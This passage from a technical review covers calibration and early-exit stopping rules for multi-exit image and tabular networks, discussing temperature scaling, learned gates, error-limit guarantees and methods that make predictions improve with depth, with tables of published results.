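Calibration on one kind of image may not carry over to another. Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, trained two six-exit convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on versions of the images with 15 types of corruption. In a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, calibration error was higher at every exit on the corrupted images than on the clean ones. Later exits also overturned more of the earlier exits' correct answers when the images were corrupted.

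Mehra and colleagues consider poor calibration the main reason the networks stopped too early on corrupted images. But they saw the same problem with a stopping rule that uses the labels of the most similar training images instead of the softmax probabilities. Corrupted images often had hidden states close to those of training images from a single wrong class. The errors are therefore partly in the hidden states, and recalibrating the probabilities can't correct an image's predicted class.

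Kubaty and colleagues tested whether temperature scaling still works when the domain changes. They trained a ResNet-34 with several exits on photographs from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in six styles, and fitted a temperature for each exit. The ECE values below are averages over the exits, and the accuracies are for the unscaled network at 75% of its full compute.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
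|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.9% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Clip art | 36.0% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Paintings | 33.7% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sketches | 22.5% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Infographics | 14.4% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Quick drawings | 2.4% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Scaling nearly eliminated the error on photographs but increased it in all five other styles, although the paper's text describes those increases as decreases. The likely explanation is that the original network was underconfident on photographs. Its training included MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. On clip art, where accuracy was much lower, that low confidence was about right. The fitted temperatures raised confidence to suit the photographs, which made it too high for the other styles.

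The low ECE on clip art before scaling was therefore probably a coincidence. More often, accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data change, according to earlier research cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

### Rare classes

A network can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for a rare class. Suppose again that 95% of patients are healthy, and an early layer gives every patient a 95% probability of being healthy. The layer's ECE is zero, but it is wrong about every ill patient with a confidence of 95%. Calculating the calibration error separately for each true class would reveal the problem, although the estimate is noisy for a small class.

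*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) studies datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. It reports that overconfidence is more serious on such datasets, and that a temperature fitted to the few examples of a rare class doesn't work well on new ones. It therefore proposes a method that allows the temperature to differ between classes. It also argues that the standard ECE gives too much weight to low-confidence examples from rare classes, and proposes using bins with equal numbers of examples. These findings are about final outputs. The gap in overconfidence between common and rare classes could be larger or smaller at an early layer, so it has to be measured separately there.

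### Recalibrating each layer

Fitting a separate temperature for each exit works well on inputs like those used for the fitting. Kubaty and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 0.21 to 0.02 in an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 and from 0.16 to 0.02 in a small vision transformer on ImageNet. In RANet, temperature scaling reduced overconfidence only from 0.48 to 0.40 at the fifth exit and from 0.40 to 0.28 at the last. A temperature that suits all images on average may not suit the difficult ones that reach the later exits.

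Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant, can also move the threshold and so could correct all four predictions at layer A. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every other. Kubaty and colleagues compared these methods in a ResNet-34 on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Vector scaling reduced the ECE from 0.13 to 0.02, the same as temperature scaling, with similar accuracy. Matrix scaling increased the ECE to 0.19 and, at a quarter of the full computation, reduced accuracy from 48.2% to 37.1%. It probably overfitted, because it has about 40,000 weights per exit. The exits in this test had trained classifiers whose thresholds needed little correction, so vector scaling might help more with readings from an unchanged final head.

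Mofakhami and colleagues replace each layer's confidence with the accuracy that the layer achieved at similar confidence on held-out images. If a layer's predictions with a confidence of 0.9 were right 70% of the time, the corrected value is 0.7. Because each range of confidence can have its own correction, the method can fix patterns that a single temperature can't. With enough examples, it would show that layer A's predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 are always wrong, but it wouldn't change those predictions. The correction still depends on new images resembling the held-out ones. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest updating it with fresh data, which in practice requires new labels.

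Another option is to change how the network is trained. With MixUp, RANet's overconfidence fell from 0.48 to 0.21 at the fifth exit and from 0.40 to 0.11 at the last. The last exit's accuracy on all images rose from 74.3% to 76.3%. The overconfidence figures with and without MixUp cover different sets of images, because the share that stopped at the first exit fell from 58% to 41%. Changing the training also produces a different network, so it can't recalibrate the early readings of an existing one.

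### Uncertain heads and combined exits

A trained head is only one of many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Meronen and colleagues account for this with a Laplace approximation, which describes the plausible weights by a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained ones. They draw several sets of logits from the resulting distribution and average the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two draws for the same input give scores of 4 and −1. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63. The average score of 1.5 would give 0.82, so disagreement between the draws lowers the confidence.

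They also combine the exits. The prediction at exit k becomes a weighted average of the probabilities from all exits up to that point:

$$p_k^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

The weight $w_m$ is the amount of computation needed to reach exit m, so later exits count for more. Taking the average adds almost no computation because the network has already calculated the earlier predictions.

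The table gives the ECE for the medium-sized networks. The Laplace rows include a fitted temperature for each exit.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.17 |
| Temperature | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
| Laplace | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| Averaged exits | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Averaged exits and temperature | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.03 |
| Averaged exits and Laplace | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.08 |

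The Laplace approximation is more elaborate than a temperature but not consistently better. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement in the Laplace row comes from the temperature, since the Laplace approximation without a fitted temperature or any other tuning reduced the ECE only to 0.172. On Caltech-256, the temperature alone gave the best calibration. The Laplace approximation clearly helped on ImageNet, where there was little error to correct. It also covers only the weights of each exit's last linear layer, so it can't account for errors in the layers that produce the hidden state.

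Averaging the exits also raised the medium network's accuracy, from 74.1% to 75.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.8% to 73.0% on ImageNet. But it made calibration worse on ImageNet, probably because averaging lowers confidence whenever exits disagree. If one exit gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their equally weighted average is 0.6. Lowering confidence helps when the exits are overconfident, but can make the result underconfident when they are well calibrated.

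Exits in the same network build on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers. *SQUAD* (2026) also describes confidence thresholds as unreliable, and instead uses a quorum among several early-exit networks. Separate networks probably share fewer errors, but running them takes more compute, and networks with similar training data may still be wrong about the same unfamiliar image.

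## Stopping the computation when an early prediction looks reliable

Early exit is the main practical use of predictions read from intermediate layers. If an intermediate prediction is already good, the network can return it and skip the remaining layers, which saves time and energy. Deciding when to stop is difficult because the correct label isn't available to check the prediction against.

### The basic algorithm

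Most early-exit methods repeat the same steps:

1. Run the next layer, or the next group of layers.
2. Decode the hidden state into class probabilities, usually with a classifier trained for that depth.
3. Calculate the entropy of the probabilities, or take the highest one.
4. If the entropy is below a threshold, or the highest probability is above one, return the prediction and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

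An input that never meets the condition gets the last layer's prediction.

With two classes, entropy and the highest probability always rank inputs in the same order of confidence, so either measure works. With more classes, the rankings can differ. If "cat" has a probability of 0.6 and "dog" has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If eight other classes share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 2.17 bits, although the highest probability is still 0.6.

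Khazem (2026), in *SAFE-KD*, credits BranchyNet (2016) with popularising early exits. BranchyNet used the entropy rule. The multi-scale dense network (MSDNet) followed in 2018. According to *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), its two main ideas are to keep coarse features of the image available at every depth and to connect layers densely so that the early classifiers don't harm the later ones.

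### One decision for a whole table

Küken and colleagues applied the entropy rule to version 2 of TabPFN, using their layer-specific decoders. Their rule makes a single decision for all n test rows of a table. The model stops at the first layer ℓ where the average entropy of the rows' predictions falls below a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p_\ell(x_i)\big) < \tau$$

They tested five thresholds on the 34 small tables of PMLBmini:

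| Threshold | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean exit layer | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0.886 | 12.0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.888 | 11.0 | +0.004 s |
| 0.2 | 0.887 | 9.8 | −0.013 s |
| 0.3 | 0.883 | 7.6 | −0.044 s |
| 0.4 | 0.873 | 6.1 | −0.069 s |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 5.3 | −0.084 s |

The entropies are probably in natural units, in which the maximum for two classes is 0.69. If so, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.80 when all rows are alike, and a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.91.

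At the strictest threshold, the model took slightly longer to run than without early exit, because decoding after every layer took more time than skipping one layer saved. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 made predictions up to 1.3 times faster. This gain is modest for skipping up to half the layers, probably because fixed overhead makes up much of the running time on such small tables.

Attention becomes expensive as tables grow, so there is more to save on larger ones. On five tables with about 4,000 to 5,400 rows, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 made prediction up to 2.2 times faster. ROC-AUC fell by up to 4% on average, but the loss varied widely between tables. The table below gives the ROC-AUC, with the mean exit layer in brackets:

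| Table | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.919 (12.0) | 0.908 (6.0) | 0.899 (5.0) |
| churn | 0.919 (9.5) | 0.885 (6.0) | 0.888 (5.0) |
| phoneme | 0.969 (12.0) | 0.969 (12.0) | 0.877 (5.0) |
| Satellite | 0.987 (5.9) | 0.972 (5.0) | 0.972 (5.0) |
| sylvine | 0.992 (8.0) | 0.971 (6.1) | 0.965 (5.0) |

On the phoneme table, the share of pairs in the wrong order roughly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 12.3%. On the small irish table, ROC-AUC was 1.000 at every threshold, so the loosest one saved seven layers without lowering it. Küken and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a setting to tune for each dataset, although their published results use the same five values throughout. Tuning would require labelled rows outside the support set, and the smallest of these tables has only 32 rows.

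No table had a mean exit layer below 5, even at the loosest threshold. Layer 5 is also where Balef and colleagues saw the classes move apart in this model.

Averaging the entropy over the test rows can make the model stop while some of its predictions are still uncertain. Suppose 80 of 100 test rows have an entropy of 0.1 and the other 20 have the maximum of 0.69. The average is 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the model stops for every row, including the 20 for which it gives both classes equal probability. The layer at which the model stops for a given row also depends on which other rows are in the test set.

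### A learned gate for each row

Liu and Ye (2026), in *TABSWIFT*, object that averaging requires the whole test set. A bank that scores loan applications as they arrive has only one row at a time. Their 24-layer model, TabSwift, uses a small trained network called a gate to decide separately for each row whether to stop.

TabSwift represents each table row as one vector and adds a few extra vectors, called registers, that collect information about the table as a whole. After every layer ℓ, the gate $g_\ell$ receives the query row's hidden state $z_\ell$ and the average of the registers, $r_\ell$. Its output passes through the function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The row stops at the first layer where this value reaches a threshold:

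$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \sigma\big(g_\ell(z_\ell, r_\ell)\big) \ge \tau\}$$

To train the gates, Liu and Ye froze the main network and added a prediction head and a gate at every layer. In classification, a gate's training target is 1 if the prediction at its layer is correct and 0 if not:

$$t_\ell = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_\ell = y]$$

For regression, which has no correct class, the target is 1 if the layer's absolute error is at most 0.05 above the final layer's, on a standardised scale. Training the added parts took about six hours on eight GPUs.

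Liu and Ye compared the gate with an entropy rule that also decides row by row. These are averages over 188 classification datasets:

| Stopping rule | Threshold | Mean layers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 24 | 83.98% |
| Gate | 0.99 | 18.16 | 83.95% |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 17.75 | 83.82% |
| Gate | 0.98 | 17.00 | 83.89% |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 15.27 | 83.67% |
| Gate | 0.95 | 14.06 | 83.70% |
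| Gate | 0.9 | 11.62 | 83.29% |

The gate uses only about one layer fewer, out of 24, than the entropy rule at the same accuracy. Most of this advantage seems to come from the registers, since without them the gate needed 15.19 layers to reach 83.70%, almost the same as the entropy rule. Information about the whole table therefore helps even when the decision concerns a single row.

Liu and Ye conclude that a large fraction of rows can stop at shallow depths with little loss, but keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the full model still took 17 layers on average. They didn't test the original rule, which averages entropy over the table, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy that rule loses. The number of layers is also only a proxy for computation, because if many queries share one support set and run together, the support rows have to continue for as long as any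 query does.

### Stopping when more layers won't help

TabSwift's gate learns to let a row continue whenever the current prediction is wrong. A row that every layer gets wrong should therefore run through all 24 layers and still receive a wrong answer. Kubaty and colleagues propose a different target for image classifiers, which is to stop at exit m if its prediction is correct or if no later exit would be correct either:

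$$t_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_m = y \text{ or } \hat{y}_e \ne y \text{ for all } e \ge m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They trained a small network at each exit to predict this target on held-out images. Its inputs are the exit's five highest class probabilities and the probabilities that earlier exits gave those classes. When a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet was limited to half the full computation, its accuracy was 62.4% with the original confidences, 63.0% after temperature scaling and 64.1% with the new rule. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 71.0%, 72.0% and 72.5%.

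Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made a calibrated MSDNet overconfident, and it achieved higher accuracy for the same computation. A stopping rule's efficiency therefore does not come from good calibration. With their target, however, an early stop no longer suggests a reliable answer, because the network may have stopped on an input it is predicted to get wrong at any depth. Their target therefore suits a device with limited power better than a system that has to warn its user about doubtful cases.

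### Why early exits look more accurate than they are

A confidence rule stops easy inputs first, so the accuracy of an exit on the inputs that stop there can be far from its accuracy on all inputs. Take 100 photographs, 60 of them easy and 40 hard, and suppose that exactly the easy ones stop at a middle layer. The table gives the number of correct predictions if every photograph is read at both layers:

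| | 60 easy photographs | 40 hard photographs | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Final layer | 58 | 28 | 86 |

The final layer is more accurate than the middle layer on both easy and hard photographs. With early exit, however, the middle layer is right 95% of the time and the final layer 70%, because the middle layer answers only the easy photographs and the final layer only the hard ones. Comparing just these two figures would therefore make the middle layer look better.

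The early-exit system gets 57 + 28 = 85 photographs right, one fewer than the full network. If the middle layer is halfway through the network, the system uses 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70% of the full network's computation. If a user lowered the threshold until every photograph stopped at the middle layer, accuracy at that layer would fall from 95% to 73%.

This is why RANet's last exit did so much worse on the images that reached it than on all images.

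The same effect appears between whole tables in the results of Küken and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.2, nine of the 34 small tables had a mean exit layer below 7, and their mean ROC-AUC was 0.975. The model always ran to layer 12 on another 13 tables, and their mean ROC-AUC was 0.816. At a threshold of 0.5, the model stopped after 5.6 layers on average for these 13 tables, and their mean ROC-AUC fell to 0.786. The early layers did well on the nine tables mainly because those tables were easy.

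Measuring a layer's accuracy requires its predictions for every input. To find how much accuracy a stopping rule loses, one has to let the stopped inputs run through the remaining layers and compare their early and final answers. In the example, this means comparing 57 correct answers with 58.

### Setting a limit on the extra errors

This comparison is the basis of a method for choosing the threshold. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, let the user set a limit ε on how much early exit may raise the error rate. For a threshold λ, the increase is

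$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_\lambda \ne y] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_L \ne y]\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_\lambda$ is the prediction with early exit and $\hat{y}_L$ is the final layer's prediction. An input that only the early exit gets right counts as −1, so it offsets an input that only the final layer gets right. Without labels, one can limit how often the early prediction differs from the final one.

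The method measures the increase $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ on n labelled calibration images and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

The second term is a safety margin in case the next input produces an error. With 100 calibration images, early exit may make at most four more errors than the full network if the limit is 5 percentage points, and no additional errors if the limit is 1 point.

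This version is meant to keep the increase within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version aims to do so with 90% probability for the particular set in use. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues tested both on ImageNet with four early-exit networks. The last two columns show how much earlier the networks stopped than their final exit, averaged over the four:

| Calibration images | Limit on extra errors | Saving, limit on average | Saving, limit with 90% probability |
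|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 47% | 0% |
| 100 | 5 points | 61% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 50% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 64% | 60% |

With only 100 images, the stricter version can't rule out an increase of more than 1 point, so the network never stops early. With 1,000 images, the stronger guarantee reduces early stopping much less.

The method's guarantee applies only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover blurred photographs if the calibration images were sharp. The method also uses one threshold for all exits.

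A third assumption is that raising the threshold never raises the average error. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues derive this from accuracy generally improving from exit to exit, but it doesn't follow, because the exit at which an input stops depends on the input. Suppose the second of two exits is more accurate overall but misclassifies ten images that the first gets right with a confidence of 0.65. If no other image has a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 there, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 adds ten errors. Plotting the error rate against the threshold shows whether this happens. In their experiments, the error on test images always stayed within the limit. Learn-then-Test, an older method, doesn't need the assumption, but it saved less computation in their language-model tests.

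The limit also applies to all inputs together. The extra errors could all fall on one exit or one rare class without breaking it.

Khazem aims at a narrower promise, a limit on the error rate among the inputs that each exit accepts. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 5%, three stopping rules gave these results:

| Rule | Error among accepted images | Share of depth used | Overall accuracy |
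|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 6.8% | 72% | 81.5% |
| Fixed entropy threshold | 7.5% | 65% | 80.9% |
| *SAFE-KD* | 4.8% | 59% | 82.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from training rather than the threshold. *SAFE-KD* also trains every exit to imitate a slowly updated copy of the network, and without that imitation it used 88% of the depth.

According to Khazem, the guarantee covers cases in which the true class gets too little confidence, which usually but not always coincide with errors. Selection weakens the guarantee further, because the method calibrates each exit on all the calibration images, but in use the second exit receives only the images that the first one declined. If those are harder, the second exit's error rate can exceed the limit.

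A fixed threshold can also become outdated when the inputs change. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, train a network to estimate how reliable each exit's confidence is. They then choose the threshold with a multi-armed bandit, which tries several options and gradually favours those with the highest reward. The threshold can therefore adjust to new inputs without labels, but how well it does so depends on how accurate the reliability estimates are for those inputs.

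### Making predictions improve with depth

Some systems, such as a car's computer, may have to interrupt the network and use its latest prediction. Each extra layer should therefore improve the prediction for the individual image, not just on average. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues found that this often doesn't happen with MSDNet on CIFAR-100. For about 25% of test images, the probability of the correct class dropped by at least 0.5 between an earlier exit and a later one. For about 30%, a correct prediction became wrong at a later exit.

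The simplest remedy is to remember the most confident prediction so far and return that one. The group's main method instead multiplies the evidence from all exits up to exit m. If $f_i(y)$ is the logit of class y at exit i, its probability becomes

$$p_m(y) = \frac{1}{Z_m}\prod_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(f_i(y),\, 0\big)^{w_i}$$

The constant $Z_m$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight $w_i$ is i divided by the total number of exits, so later exits count for more. A class whose logit is zero or negative at any exit gets a probability of zero from then on. If every class has a probability of zero, the method uses the current exit's ordinary softmax probabilities instead.

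Suppose a network with two exits gives these logits:

| Class | Logit, exit 1 | Logit, exit 2 | Softmax, exit 1 | Softmax, exit 2 | Product, exit 1 | Product, exit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| dog | 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ship | −1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "cat" falls by 0.27 instead of 0.79, and "ship" can't come back after the first exit has ruled it out. But the probability of "cat" still falls, so the method doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

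A cruder version does guarantee that a class that survives to the last exit never loses probability along the way. Each exit votes only yes or no on each class, and the classes that have received a yes from every exit so far share the probability equally. A surviving class therefore has a probability of 0.1 when ten classes remain and 0.25 when four remain. This helps only if the correct class survives, and it lowers accuracy considerably because the network has to guess among the remaining classes.

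The practical version kept accuracy about the same and needs no retraining. On ImageNet, the correct class's probability never fell by more than 0.01 for any test image in the three networks shown. On CIFAR-100, the share of images where MSDNet lost a correct answer fell from about 30% to 13%. The method works less well with few classes, and Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the most confident prediction when there are fewer than five classes. The method also makes the first exits underconfident, and in preliminary tests it helped less when the network determined when to stop.

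Training can produce steady improvement too, at least on the training images. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, studied residual networks that learn all their exits together. Training minimises the final loss plus γ times the loss at each intermediate exit. If this total is at most J, the number of exits with a loss above ε can be at most

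$$\frac{J}{\gamma\,\varepsilon}$$

because each of them adds at least γε to the total. With J = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 20 exits, whether the network has 50 or 500. The group proved that J doesn't grow with depth if training comes close to the optimum and if adding layers can reduce the training loss exponentially. They also proved that some confidence threshold then stops every training image within a fixed number of exits, and that any image stopping before the final output has the correct class.

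The proof doesn't extend to new images. In the group's experiments on CIFAR-10, which used a network with 54 residual blocks and an exit after each, test accuracy rose with depth much as training accuracy did. But the test loss fell at first and then rose, because the network became increasingly confident in the wrong class for the images it misclassified. Waiting for higher confidence doesn't filter out those errors, since later layers can raise the confidence without correcting the answer.
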